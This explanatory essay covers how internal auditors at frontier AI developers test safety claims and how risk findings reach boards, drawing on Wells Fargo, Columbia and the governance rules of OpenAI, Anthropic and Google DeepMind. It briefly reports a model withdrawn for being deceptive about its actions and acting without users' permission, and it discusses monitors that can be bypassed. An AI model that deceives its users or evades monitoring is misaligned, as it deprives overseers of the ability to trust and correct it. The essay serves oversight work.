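The American bank Wells Fargo had a large audit department with a direct line to the board, but it failed to stop thousands of employees, under pressure to meet sales goals, from misconduct that included opening millions of accounts without customers' permission. In January 2020, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks in the United States, brought charges against several executives, including David Julian, the chief auditor, and Paul McLinko, who led the audits of the division that ran the branches. The OCC's *Final Decision of the Comptroller of the Currency* (2025) concerns these two men, who both contested its findings.

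Julian reported to the chair of the board's audit committee and regularly spoke at board and committee meetings. The audit department's charter covered fraud and whether the bank's pay schemes encouraged appropriate behaviour. A regulator looking only at these arrangements would have found little wrong.

The auditors also knew about the problem. In 2013, the bank's head of investigations told the audit department that sales misconduct was his top concern. The Los Angeles Times published two articles about it that year, and after the first, Julian raised it with a management risk committee. For almost all of the next three years, the committee ranked sales conduct among the bank's five highest risks in its reports.

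But from 2014 to 2016, no audit tested how staff opened accounts in the branches, where much of the misconduct took place. In 2014, the auditors examined telephone and online sales. They planned a 2015 audit that would have covered sales practices in the branches, but that October they removed sales practices from its scope, with McLinko's approval. Months earlier, the OCC had warned the bank that its auditors were doing too little on sales practices. The bank had promised a comprehensive approach and named McLinko as one of the executives responsible.

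Julian told the audit committee three times, the last in February 2016, that this audit would focus on "account opening and sales practices". He testified that he didn't learn of the change until March 2016. If that is true, the audit department was also failing to report upward, and Julian, the chief auditor, gave the committee assurances that his staff's change had already made false. The OCC held him responsible anyway, because he had known since May 2015 that such a change was possible and should have made sure the work got done.

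In May 2015, soon after the Los Angeles City Attorney sued the bank over its sales practices, Julian told the board's risk committee that his auditors had done work in this area and found nothing systemic. They had not been testing the branches, so the risk went underreported because nobody was looking. In October 2015, the audit department rated the bank's management of sales practices as needing improvement, but according to an OCC examiner, it never shared that rating outside the department. Julian gave the board a "weak" rating in May 2017, after the bank had dropped the sales goals that caused the trouble.

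McLinko seems to have given up his independence to keep good relations with the people he audited. He told his team that he wanted the division's leaders to see the auditors as "more of a partner", and he promised two of those leaders that they would find no surprises in reports to the board's committees. One of the two, the division's risk officer Claudia Russ Anderson, made changes to a draft audit report, and those changes ended up in the final version. McLinko didn't report to either leader, and the OCC's decision doesn't describe them as threatening him.

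### The auditors' defence

Julian argued that he had reported the problem, that the directors had also heard about it from others, and that repeating it endlessly would have buried more useful information. The OCC replied that a serious risk that stays unsolved for years needs repeating. Julian's department could tell them that the bank's own auditors had never tested account opening in the branches during those years, which the directors couldn't learn from their other sources, including a lawsuit and press reports.

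He also said his staff had used "business monitoring", a recognised practice in which auditors follow a unit's reports and meetings while its controls are changing. The OCC accepted that monitoring can be appropriate, but not as a replacement for years of testing. AI developers change their safeguards constantly, so their auditors could easily use the same excuse to postpone a test.

McLinko argued that the managers below him planned and carried out the audits. His expert witness testified that his audit planning had met professional standards and the bank's own policies. The OCC disagreed and treated the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards as a baseline that didn't settle the matter. Those standards seem to leave a good deal to judgement, since an expert could defend his planning under them.

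Hindsight makes some of these decisions look worse than they did at the time. The OCC relied partly on a sworn statement from 2018, in which Julian said it was clear his department hadn't done enough, "based on what I know now". In American Banker's *David Julian, ex-Wells Fargo exec who battled OCC, sounds off*, he said he had made a 2018 statement "with the benefit of hindsight". The OCC did accept that a 2013 audit of the team overseeing sales conduct was sufficient coverage for that year.

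In January 2025, the OCC fined Julian $7 million and McLinko $1.5 million. Both appealed, and in April the OCC (2025) announced that they had settled for $100,000 and $50,000. According to Reg Report's *Pair of Wells Fargo auditors reaches settlement with regulator* (2025), the settlements also require both men to ensure that any future audits they do for a bank are independent or objective. Because the settlements ended the appeal, it remains unclear how the findings would have fared in court.

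Julian's departure also bears on the rule about removal. He told American Banker that Wells Fargo put him on paid leave for about a year because its leaders saw him as part of the solution. He said Charlie Scharf, who became chief executive in October 2019, then decided Julian should retire. The bank declined to comment. If his account is right, an executive initiated the chief auditor's removal, though the board may have approved it. The rule protects a chief auditor only if directors are willing to refuse such a request.

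### What research on other companies suggests

Scandals attract far more attention than successful audits, so one failed department can't show how well internal audit usually works. Studies of many companies avoid this bias. Schuett cites several that associate internal audit with better financial performance, lower perceived risk, stronger internal controls and better fraud prevention.

An association like this doesn't prove that the auditors caused the improvement. A profitable, well-run company can afford a good audit team, and would probably suffer less fraud even without one. Good auditors also uncover more fraud for a study to count, which can make them look less effective. Lower perceived risk is the least convincing of the benefits, since an audit team could produce it by reassuring everybody without checking anything. For example, Julian's remarks in May 2015 probably lowered the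 risk that Wells Fargo's directors perceived.

Studies of IT audits are closer to the work at an AI company. Schuett cites Steinbart and colleagues (2012), who found that internal IT audits can improve information security, which a frontier developer needs to protect its models from theft. He also cites Stoel and colleagues (2012), who found that auditors' technical competence and good relationships with the people they audit both contribute to the quality of such audits. The finding about competence supports the worry about scarce expertise.

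That second finding complicates the lesson of Wells Fargo, where an auditor got on too well with the unit he audited. Merhout and Havelka (2008) argue for a partnership between IT managers and auditors. Auditors need some goodwill, because staff who fear them will hide problems. An OCC examiner said auditors may be partners of the company but not of the unit they are auditing.

In practice, the distinction may depend mainly on who controls the findings. An audited manager should be able to see a draft, correct factual errors and add a written reply. In the pathogen case, the team lead could fairly object if an auditor had counted the same transcript twice. But if the team lead could also change "serious weakness" to "area for improvement", the board would again be reading the team lead's opinion of their own work. A board could guard against this by asking to see both the first draft and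 the final version of an audit report.

### Independence on paper

The formal rules are best at preventing open interference. If a chief executive wants to dismiss the chief auditor, cut the audit budget or block access to records, the rules either put the decision before the board or require the chief auditor to tell the board about it. This makes it less risky for an auditor to report bad news, and easier to prove afterwards that a finding was suppressed.

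The rules in the table do much less about an auditor who doesn't want to find anything. None would have stopped Julian's department from choosing telephone sales over branches, because auditors largely choose what to audit. The board approves the plan, but directors who read a list of 50 audits may not notice that the most important one is missing. They could ask for a list of the company's highest risks, with the audits that tested each one. At Wells Fargo, that list would have had no audits next to branch sales for three years.

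Directors at a frontier developer could use the same list. If biological misuse is among the highest risks, they should be able to see which audit examined the biology tests and when, whether the auditors read any raw transcripts, and what the audit left out. Directors could also talk to junior auditors occasionally, and bring in outsiders to assess the audit team, which the standards also provide for.

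Most of this evidence comes from banks and other companies whose auditors deal mainly with money. A bank's auditors can ask customers whether they agreed to open an account, and the answer is usually yes or no. Auditors of a frontier model may have to decide whether 12 partly useful answers about a pathogen amount to a serious risk. A bank's auditors also know that a regulator may examine their work and fine them for it. When Schuett wrote in 2024, frontier developers had no legal duty even to have an audit team. If a developer's auditors failed as Wells Fargo's did, the public might never find out.

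## How would an internal auditor test a claim that a model is safe?

An auditor tests a safety claim by working backwards from its wording to the evidence. An invented example shows the steps. Some months after the pathogen case, the same developer has trained a new model, and its safety team sends the executives this claim:

"The model is below our threshold for biological weapons. With strong elicitation, it gave usable help in none of 2,400 test episodes. We monitor all internal use. All employees may therefore use the model."

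Testing the claim matters even though it covers only internal use, because a model can fail there in ways that earlier tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such failures during limited internal use of a model trained for long-running tasks. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added monitoring before it let some staff use the model again.

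The threshold matters too. For example, if staff wrongly place a model below the level that OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls "High", the company may deploy it without the safeguards that level requires.

### Choosing the audit and its scope

The chief auditor can't check every claim, so Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing audits by risk. Auditors list what could go wrong, rate each risk by likelihood and impact, and trace how it could cause harm. They then audit the controls where the most risk remains. In Gomez and colleagues' hypothetical list, theft of a model scores 15, while a test that misses a dangerous ability scores 10. But the risk from faulty tests is rising, and nobody has assessed it yet.

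The chief auditor in the example has a similar list. Her team audited protection against theft last quarter, so she chooses the biology tests. The sample plan by Gomez and colleagues sets aside 100 working days for auditing the tests of one dangerous ability, or four weeks of work for five people.

She then decides how much of the claim to cover. An audit of the model itself gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it can hold up a release and its results go out of date fastest. An audit of the surrounding systems can show whether the company would notice misuse, but not how often the model would help with it. Checking who approved the model takes little effort and the results stay valid longer, but the right people may have approved it on bad evidence. The claim depends on all three, so she includes them and limits the audit to one model and one threshold. Her written scope lists what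 the audit leaves out, such as the model's hacking abilities.

An auditor who takes the scope of the test from the company's published rules could miss risks those rules don't cover. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, applies to models the company has deployed externally. It covers internal use only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An auditor who checked only whether staff followed it might never ask whether an employee could misuse an unreleased model.

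### Auditors and access

Nobody on the audit team can judge whether an answer about a pathogen would be useful to an attacker. The company could hire a biologist as a permanent auditor. Employees know the company well and keep its secrets inside, but outsiders may not trust a company that checks itself. Handing the whole audit to a contractor would be quicker to arrange and look more independent, but the company would have to share the most secrets, and a contractor that also sells consulting services may not want to upset a customer. The chief auditor chooses the mix that Gomez and colleagues favour, keeping control of the audit and contracting a biologist for two weeks. This takes more coordination, and the company must settle in advance who is responsible for each finding.

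They also sort the information auditors need into four types. Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, describes how the company intends to work. Procedural information describes its methods. Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows whether staff follow those methods. Technical information includes transcripts, system logs and the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). This type gives the best evidence about the model but could do the most damage if leaked.

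The biologist therefore reads the transcripts in a "clean room", a computer environment that has no outside network access, blocks file copying, and records everything she does. The audit team doesn't ask for the weights, because it can test the claim without them.

If the company refused to show the transcripts, the auditors could still examine the testing method. METR did this in 2025 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, working from documents and recommending changes. Without the transcripts, though, the auditors would have to tell the board that they could give only limited assurance, and why.

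### From each sentence to its evidence

The auditors now take the claim apart and ask what would have to exist if each sentence were true.

| Sentence | Evidence the auditors request | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| "The model is below our threshold" | The wording of the threshold and a list of the tests | The threshold concerns every stage of making a weapon, but the tests left out two stages |
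| "Usable help in none of 2,400 test episodes" | All transcripts, the grading instructions and records of computing time | An AI grader marked 2,360 episodes harmless, and nobody read them |
| "We monitor all internal use" | A list of every tool that can reach the model, and the response to a harmless test alert | One coding tool bypasses the monitor |
| "All employees may therefore use the model" | Digital fingerprints of the tested model and the one on company servers | The fingerprints differ, because the model had two more weeks of training after the tests |

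A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and the code changes if anyone changes the file. Auditors can compare two fingerprints in minutes, without any knowledge of biology. They use the records of computing time to check that they have received every transcript, since they can't find a fault in an episode whose transcript is missing.

The AI grader flagged 40 of the 2,400 episodes, and specialists read those 40 and judged them harmless. Everyone relied on the grader for the other 2,360, although "none of 2,400" in the claim sounds as if people checked them all.

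### How many transcripts to read

At 15 minutes each, the biologist would need almost 15 weeks to read all 2,360 episodes, so the auditors draw a random sample. Suppose the grader misjudged a share p of them. The chance that a sample of n episodes contains at least one misjudged case is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 5% and the biologist reads 59 episodes, this gives 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Reading them takes her about 15 hours. (The rule of three gives nearly the same sample size, 60.) The calculation depends on conditions that don't always hold.

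| Situation | Chance that 59 episodes reveal a misjudged case | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% misjudged, random sample, expert reader | 95% | 59 |
| 1% misjudged, random sample, expert reader | 45% | 299 |
| 5% misjudged, random sample, reader recognises one in five | 45% | 299 |
| 5% misjudged, random sample, reader recognises none | 0% | No number is enough |
| Management chooses the sample | Unknown | No number guarantees it |

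A team lead who chooses the sample might mislead the auditors without meaning to, for example by picking short transcripts because they are easy to explain. If the model gives useful answers only late in long conversations, a sample of 59 short transcripts will include none of those answers, however many of them the grader misjudged. The auditors therefore draw the sample themselves from the full list and don't tell the team which episodes they chose.

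An auditor with no training in biology could read every transcript and miss every dangerous answer. To test the reader, the auditors can secretly mix in transcripts that other experts have already judged dangerous. If the reader misses most of them, finding nothing dangerous in the other transcripts is only weak evidence that the model is safe.

The biologist finds that the model gave usable help in three of the 59 episodes, or about 5%. The 95% interval runs from roughly 1% to 14%, so the grader may have misjudged between about 25 and 330 of the 2,360 episodes. The auditors can't yet judge how dangerous the model is, but they know the claim that it never gave usable help is wrong.

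The auditor might also read the 40 episodes the grader was least certain about. This is a good way to find more faults, but the auditor couldn't add the results to the random sample used to estimate the error rate, because these episodes were chosen for being doubtful.

### Repeating the tests and interviewing staff

Employees will use a later version of the model than the one the team tested, so the auditors send the same 59 requests to that version. The biologist finds usable help in four of its answers. The auditors report that the later version also gives usable help. They don't claim that the extra training made the model more dangerous, because the increase from three to four could easily be chance.

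The auditors interview the five testers one at a time, without their team lead, because people in a group may wait for the most senior person to answer and then agree. The auditors ask open questions, such as "What would you have tested with two more weeks?", because a tester can answer "Did you follow the procedure?" with just a yes. Two testers separately mention that a biology specialist was supposed to check the grader's work, but that the team lead cancelled the check when an executive brought the internal launch forward.

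The auditors then look for the cancelled appointment in the team's calendar and cite it in their report. This guards against a false accusation and protects the two testers, because the team lead can't tell from the report who spoke.

### One finding in full

Before the audit, the auditors defined their ratings. "High" means the company should restrict the activity until the fault is fixed, and "medium" means the fault can wait up to three months. Ratings still take judgement. Gomez and colleagues give only a "medium" rating to a sample finding in which a company deleted conversation records before investigators could use them. A developer that couldn't reconstruct a serious incident might reasonably rate the same fault higher.

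The finding about the grader reads:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| What we expected | The testing procedure requires a biology specialist to read a random sample of the episodes that the AI grader marks harmless, before anyone approves internal use. |
| What we found | No specialist read any of the 2,360 episodes. In a random sample of 59, our biologist found three in which the model gave usable help. The true share probably lies between 1% and 14%. |
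| Why it happened | The grader's instructions counted only complete laboratory instructions as usable help. The team lead cancelled the specialist's check after an executive brought the launch forward by two weeks. The approval form doesn't ask about the check. |
| What could follow | The model may be above the threshold. An employee, or an intruder with an employee's account, could get help with a pathogen without facing the extra safeguards that the safety framework requires. |
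| Rating | High |
| Who must fix it, and by when | The head of research limits access to the 30 people who need it for testing by March 23, and adds the check to the approval form by April 3. The head of biology testing corrects the grader's instructions, repeats all 2,400 episodes on the current version, and has a specialist check the results by April 17. |

Each part lets the board ask a different question. If the auditors had left out the cause, the company might have corrected only the grader, and someone could have cancelled the check again the next time a launch came early.

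The head of biology testing replies in writing. She accepts the facts and the dates but asks for a "medium" rating, because two of the three answers contained information from textbooks. The auditors print her objection beside the finding but keep their original rating, since nobody has read the other 2,301 episodes. If she had refused to act, an executive would have had to accept the risk in their own name, and the board would have seen that decision.

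On April 17 she reports that the work is finished. With the new instructions, specialists have found usable help in 90 of the 2,400 repeated episodes, or about 4%. The auditors check for themselves whether the grader now works by drawing a fresh random sample from the episodes it still marks harmless. They read 299 this time, because if the grader still misjudged 1% of those episodes, a sample of 59 would contain no errors about 55% of the time.

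They also check that the team hasn't only trained the model to refuse the three requests in the finding. Gomez and colleagues advise auditors to verify that a fix addresses the root cause rather than particular prompts. The auditors keep the finding about the approval form open until the next model comes up for approval and they can see that a specialist did the check.

The safety team and the executives must now decide again whether the model is below the threshold. The auditors take no part in that decision, but they must make sure the board is told "90 of 2,400" instead of the "none" it would otherwise have heard.

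### When to audit again

High-risk areas usually get an audit once a year, which may not be often enough at a frontier developer. Quarterly audits would give the board more recent information but take testers away from their work. An incident or an unexpected jump in a model's ability can justify an extra audit. Gomez and colleagues also describe continuous auditing, in which software checks controls all the time. It finds faults quickly and takes little staff time once it works, but it is expensive to build, handles sensitive data and must itself be checked.

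A company can test each control at a different interval. In the example, a program could compare the model's fingerprints every night, and auditors could sample the grader's work for each major model and review the approval process once a year. The chief auditor should also revise her list of risks at least every quarter, which costs far less than doing more audits.

### The earlier SMACTR procedure

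*Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), by Raji, Smart and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed an earlier procedure for auditing AI inside a company. The procedure is called SMACTR after its five stages: scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection. Before testing a product, auditors consider whom it could harm, find out who built it and how it could fail, and collect documents about its model and data. The paper describes the work as "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical".

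SMACTR measures a product against the company's own ethical principles, such as fairness and privacy. One of its invented examples is a photo booth triggered by a smile, which may work badly for autistic people or people from cultures where smiling is less common. The auditor in the biology case has a narrower standard, a capability threshold, but has to examine more of the company, including who approved the model and whether the monitoring works. SMACTR also takes place before launch, which may be after staff have started using the model. It doesn't cover how to choose which systems to audit, which is where Gomez and colleagues begin.

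Under SMACTR, auditors also work more closely with the product team and may help write missing documents. This can be useful at a young company that has written little down, but the auditors may later have to judge their own work. In the biology case, the auditors would report a missing grading procedure and leave the testing team to write it.

Some of SMACTR's methods would suit either kind of audit. Raji and colleagues recommend listing the ways a system could fail before testing it, and they warn that yes-or-no checklists can turn into box-ticking.

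### What OpenAI's safety cases would let an auditor test

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers write a safety case before starting a frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called these safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

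Several of OpenAI's proposed measures are specific enough to test. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the technical ones. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run.

| Proposed measure | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Every senior reviewer can veto a run | Look for runs that a reviewer stopped or changed, and interview reviewers singly about runs they doubted |
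| Staff record their dissent | Check that they did so before the run began, and that somebody answered |
| A run pauses if nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time | Send a harmless alert at 3 a.m. without warning the staff on call |
| Nobody can alter the stored transcripts of AI agents | Try to change a dummy transcript from an administrator's account |
| The developer sets limits on how often a model may recognise that it is being tested | Check that staff set the limit before they saw the result |

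An auditor may find it hard to interpret a year in which reviewers vetoed no runs. Every run may have been safe, or the reviewers may have been afraid to use their veto. OpenAI suggested that performance reviews hold the managers who lead a run accountable for its safety case and any incidents. This would reward careful preparation, but it would also give managers a reason not to record incidents. An auditor could check for missing incidents by comparing the managers' records with alerts from the monitoring system.

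In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to break the rules as an incident even when a safeguard stops it. This would help auditors, because blocked attempts show how often the company depends on its last safeguard. He also doubted that all the measures together would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

The September guidelines covered training but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) says a safety case holds only for "a given context", so a good one for training in a closed environment wouldn't support letting all employees use the model.

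In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026, OpenAI said that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before external use. It added that an internal advisory group "may" review these decisions and that a board committee may oversee them. An auditor would ask for a list of the decisions that neither the group nor the committee saw.

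### Signs of a failing audit

A failing audit team can produce plenty of reports, so directors have to look at what the reports cover and what happens to them. One bad sign is a scope that avoids the largest risks. Auditors can spend a year checking signatures and policies, which requires no specialists and annoys few people. Directors should also compare the scope they approved with the scope in the final report, since the auditors may have dropped the hardest part, as auditors did at Wells Fargo.

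Findings may also become milder between the draft and the final report. A change is legitimate when a manager supplies new evidence, which the auditors should record. Over a year, directors can count how many severity ratings went down and how many went up after managers commented. If 12 went down and none went up, the managers probably have too much influence.

The same finding may return every year. The company may have fixed only the example in the report, the person responsible may have lacked the money or authority to do more, or the auditors may have closed the finding because a manager told them it was fixed. Directors can ask how old each open finding is and how often its deadline has moved. They should also watch for old findings under new names. For example, "incomplete expert review" one year and "opportunities to strengthen grading" the next may both mean that nobody is reading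 the transcripts.

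## How can risk findings reach the people who can stop a release?

An auditor's finding has to get past the same obstacles as a researcher's, because each person who passes it on may shorten or soften it. Suppose four people handle a finding in turn, and each passes it on intact with probability 0.8. The chance that it reaches the board intact is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 41%

If a risk finding passes through four people on its way to the board, and each has an independent 80% chance of relaying it accurately, it has about a 41% chance of arriving intact. Removing two of the four people would raise that chance to 64%. Keeping all four and halving their error rate would raise it to 66%.

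A second route helps more. Suppose internal audit also reports to the board, and its version arrives intact 70% of the time. If the two routes fail independently, both fail about 18% of the time (0.59 × 0.30), so at least one intact version arrives about 82% of the time.

Real routes are less independent than this, because they often start with the same researcher and the same test. Suppose the researcher softens one finding in five before anybody else sees it, while each route keeps its overall success rate. Once a finding has left the researcher intact, the management route then works 51% of the time and the audit route 87.5%. The chance that at least one intact version arrives is

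0.8 × (1 − 0.49 × 0.125) ≈ 75%

Adding more routes after the researcher can't raise the chance above 80%. An auditor avoids this limit by reading the raw transcripts instead of relying on the researcher's summary. Routes can also fail together because one executive controls both teams' budgets, or because everyone has come to see a certain kind of result as normal. If the board receives one intact version and one mild version, it still has to decide which to believe.

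### The briefing on Columbia's foam strike

On January 16, 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia and hit its left wing 82 seconds after launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers tried to estimate the damage, and on January 24 they briefed NASA managers.

One of their slides, titled "Review of Test Data Indicates Conservatism for Tile Penetration", compared the strike with earlier tests. A hurried reader would probably take that title as good news. The last line gave the volume of the foam as 1,920 cubic inches, against 3 cubic inches for the piece in the tests. The foam was 640 times as large, so the tests were a poor guide to the damage.

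The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report (2003) reproduced an analysis of the slide by Edward Tufte, an expert on presenting data. The investigators thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it concerned a threat to the crew's lives. A manager who had heard the briefing summarised its conclusion aloud for the team in charge of the mission, and the team hardly discussed the uncertainty. On February 1, hot gas entered the damaged wing as Columbia returned to Earth, and all seven people on board died.

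Other routes failed too. Engineers tried three times to get pictures of the wing taken in orbit, but managers didn't pursue the requests. One engineer, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the refusal close to irresponsible but never sent it because, he later told investigators, he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. These routes all led to the same small group of managers, who knew that foam had hit shuttles before without causing a disaster. The managers never considered a rescue. It would have been difficult and dangerous, so even a better slide might not have saved the crew.

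### Remedies and how they fail

A company can decide in advance which results staff must escalate to someone with more authority. OpenAI adopted such a rule for its monitoring alerts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If an alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In the pathogen case, a similar rule might require the researcher to send the transcripts to a board committee within two days whenever a model gives usable help. The researcher would then only be following a rule, as when responding to an auditor's request for transcripts.

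Such a rule depends on how staff label a result. If the team lead decides that the 12 transcripts show "relevant knowledge" rather than "usable help", nobody has to escalate them. The rule also misses dangers its writers didn't think of. Frequent false alarms make it tempting to dismiss alerts, especially under a short deadline. If only one alert in 50 is real, someone who dismisses every alert will be right 98% of the time.

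The company can protect the content of a finding by attaching the original to every summary. The researcher might write one page that nobody else may edit and attach two or three of the worst transcripts. But busy directors may not open the attachment, and a researcher who knows that directors will read the page may soften it in advance. Pathogen details may also be too dangerous to circulate. The company can make differences between the summary and the original easier to spot by requiring whoever writes the summary to list what they left out.

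People who disagree with a decision can record their reasons. This works better if reviewers write down their views before they hear anyone else's. Suppose five reviewers put the chance that a model is above the threshold at 2%, 3%, 5%, 5% and 40%. Their average is 11%, but the board would learn more from seeing the 40% estimate and asking that reviewer to explain it. Recorded dissent fails when nobody has to answer it, because the company can then release the model anyway and cite the objection as proof of a careful process.

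A company can require a named executive to accept a risk in writing, so that one person, rather than a committee, is responsible for the decision. The statement should list the evidence the executive has read and the date the acceptance expires. For example, the head of research might read all of the 12 transcripts and accept the risk they show until June 30. Without these details, signing can become routine, and an executive who signed after reading a softened summary can later say that nobody told them about the risk.

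Directors who ask for a list of open findings by age should look at the oldest serious findings rather than the average age. If a company has 20 minor findings that are 10 days old and one serious finding that is 300 days old, the average is about 24 days. Staff can improve the average by closing easy findings first. The list also omits risks that nobody reported.

Finally, the board can meet without management present, both with the chief auditor and with the researchers who ran the tests. A researcher could answer questions that an executive has never thought about. Directors should hold these meetings before every major release, because if they hold them only when they suspect a problem, attending one marks a researcher as a complainer. The meetings achieve little if no director knows enough to ask, for example, how many attempts the model had at each test question.

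### When decision-makers discount a warning

The OpenAI executives who insisted that tests go ahead had received a clear email from their own employees, so remedies for lost messages would not have changed what they knew. If a board acts on only half the intact findings it receives, the 82% from the two-route example falls back to 41%.

Decision-makers may discount a warning when the people raising it have to prove the danger. According to the Columbia investigators, engineers had to prove that the wing was unsafe, although NASA usually demanded proof of safety. The engineers needed pictures to do this, but managers saw no reason to get them without that proof. An AI company can end up in the same position if it refuses to delay a release without strong evidence of danger and also refuses the extra testing time needed to produce that evidence.

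An executive can also understand a warning and still have a reason to ignore it. Suppose a delay would cost the company $50 million, and there is a 5% chance that the warning is right and a release would cause $10 billion of harm, of which the company would bear $200 million. The total expected harm is $500 million, ten times the cost of the delay, but the company's expected loss is only $10 million. An executive who considers only the company's money will release the model, however well the researchers wrote their report. Changing that decision requires somebody with authority who also counts the harm to outsiders, or a law that makes the company bear more of it.

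This may be why some findings are easier to act on than others. When OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking users for permission. thezvi, who quotes the interview, adds that Sam Altman described the cancellation as a normal decision about a model that wouldn't have been good for users. In this case, safety and sales were both reasons to cancel. A model that helps one customer in a million with a pathogen may still please all the others, which would leave safety as the only reason.

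Executives are sometimes right to discount a warning, since researchers can be wrong and may not know about every safeguard. But an executive who does so should have to write down why the warning is unconvincing and which test result would change the decision. This record makes it harder for the executive to raise the standard of proof if that result later appears.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

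The three developers' published rules differ in who makes the decision and when directors hear about it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, who draft a Risk Report | Staff, who prepare a safety case |
| Who decides | The chief executive or someone the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The Launch Review forum approves model releases |
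| Who can overrule | The board, and its Safety and Security Committee | The board, under ordinary company law | Alphabet's board, under ordinary company law |
| What directors see | Briefings from management, and reports they ask for | The Risk Report, the decision and internal feedback | Some directors sit on the AGI Futures Council |

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and safeguards. It can recommend release, more tests or stronger safeguards. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership can also decide without the group. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, and members serve one-year terms, so a member who hopes for reappointment has a reason not to object too often. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting this framework, according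 to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

The board committee has more power on paper than the advisory group. Under the terms on which Delaware's attorney general accepted OpenAI's restructuring, the committee may halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it (Delaware News, 2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the company, and its chair may not sit on the company's board. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission in safety decisions, not the financial interests of stockholders. If directors follow this rule, they should count the whole $500 million in the earlier example instead of the company's $10 million.

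But the committee can act only on risks it knows about. When OpenAI reorganised it in 2024, The Decoder reported that senior management would brief it on the safety tests for major releases. Its members therefore depend largely on executives for the information they need to overrule management. They can demand more, but they have to know what to ask for. In an Associated Press interview published by Fortune (2025), the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, said it could request delays until the company had put certain safeguards in place. He declined to say whether it had ever had to halt a release, so the public can't tell whether this power has ever made a difference.

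In July 2026 OpenAI also moved its safety department under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said this would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development and launch decisions. That could prevent problems from surfacing only nine days before a release. The move also sends safety findings to an executive who is responsible for research.

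Anthropic puts its findings in a Risk Report, which it publishes every three to six months. Each report describes how a model could cause catastrophic harm, the test results, the safeguards and the risk that remains. It also explains why Anthropic believes the benefits justify that risk. Staff outside the drafting group comment on weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the decision.

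Anthropic then requires these two to send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders that appoints directors. The feedback lets directors read criticisms that the final report may have played down, but they normally receive it after the decision. The board and the Trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already available.

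Anthropic also shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees. Many of them probably know something about the tests and could notice if a bad result is missing. This check doesn't depend on any one manager, but it works only if a reader who notices an omission speaks up.

Not every release comes with a Risk Report, but Anthropic publishes a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. If an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after recognising this. A later Risk Report must review how the company decided to use the model internally. That review can reveal a bad decision, but staff may have been using the model for weeks by then.

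The Trust's independence is hard to judge from outside. Yoshino and Lemos (2026) note in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that directors appointed by the Trust hold a majority on Anthropic's board, but that the Trust's governing agreement is not public, trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders can override some of the Trust's decisions. Yoshino and Lemos both belong to the Oversight Board, which rules on content disputes at Meta, and they recommend similar bodies.

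Google DeepMind's current framework, dated April 2026, requires an "appropriate corporate governance body" to approve a safety case before general release when a model has reached a critical level of a dangerous ability, according to a summary by ConductAtlas. This is stricter than asking for a recommendation, but its value depends on who sits on the approving body. Google (2026) says its Launch Review forum approves model releases. The AGI Futures Council, which complements the forum, includes senior managers and members of Alphabet's board, so some directors may hear about risks without waiting for a board meeting. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, frontierrisk calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

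At OpenAI and Anthropic, executives can usually release a model without asking directors first. This lets people who understand the model act quickly, and a part-time board couldn't review every small update. But for a model near a capability threshold, the directors' power to overrule executives is much more useful before release than after.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

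- Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from breaking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
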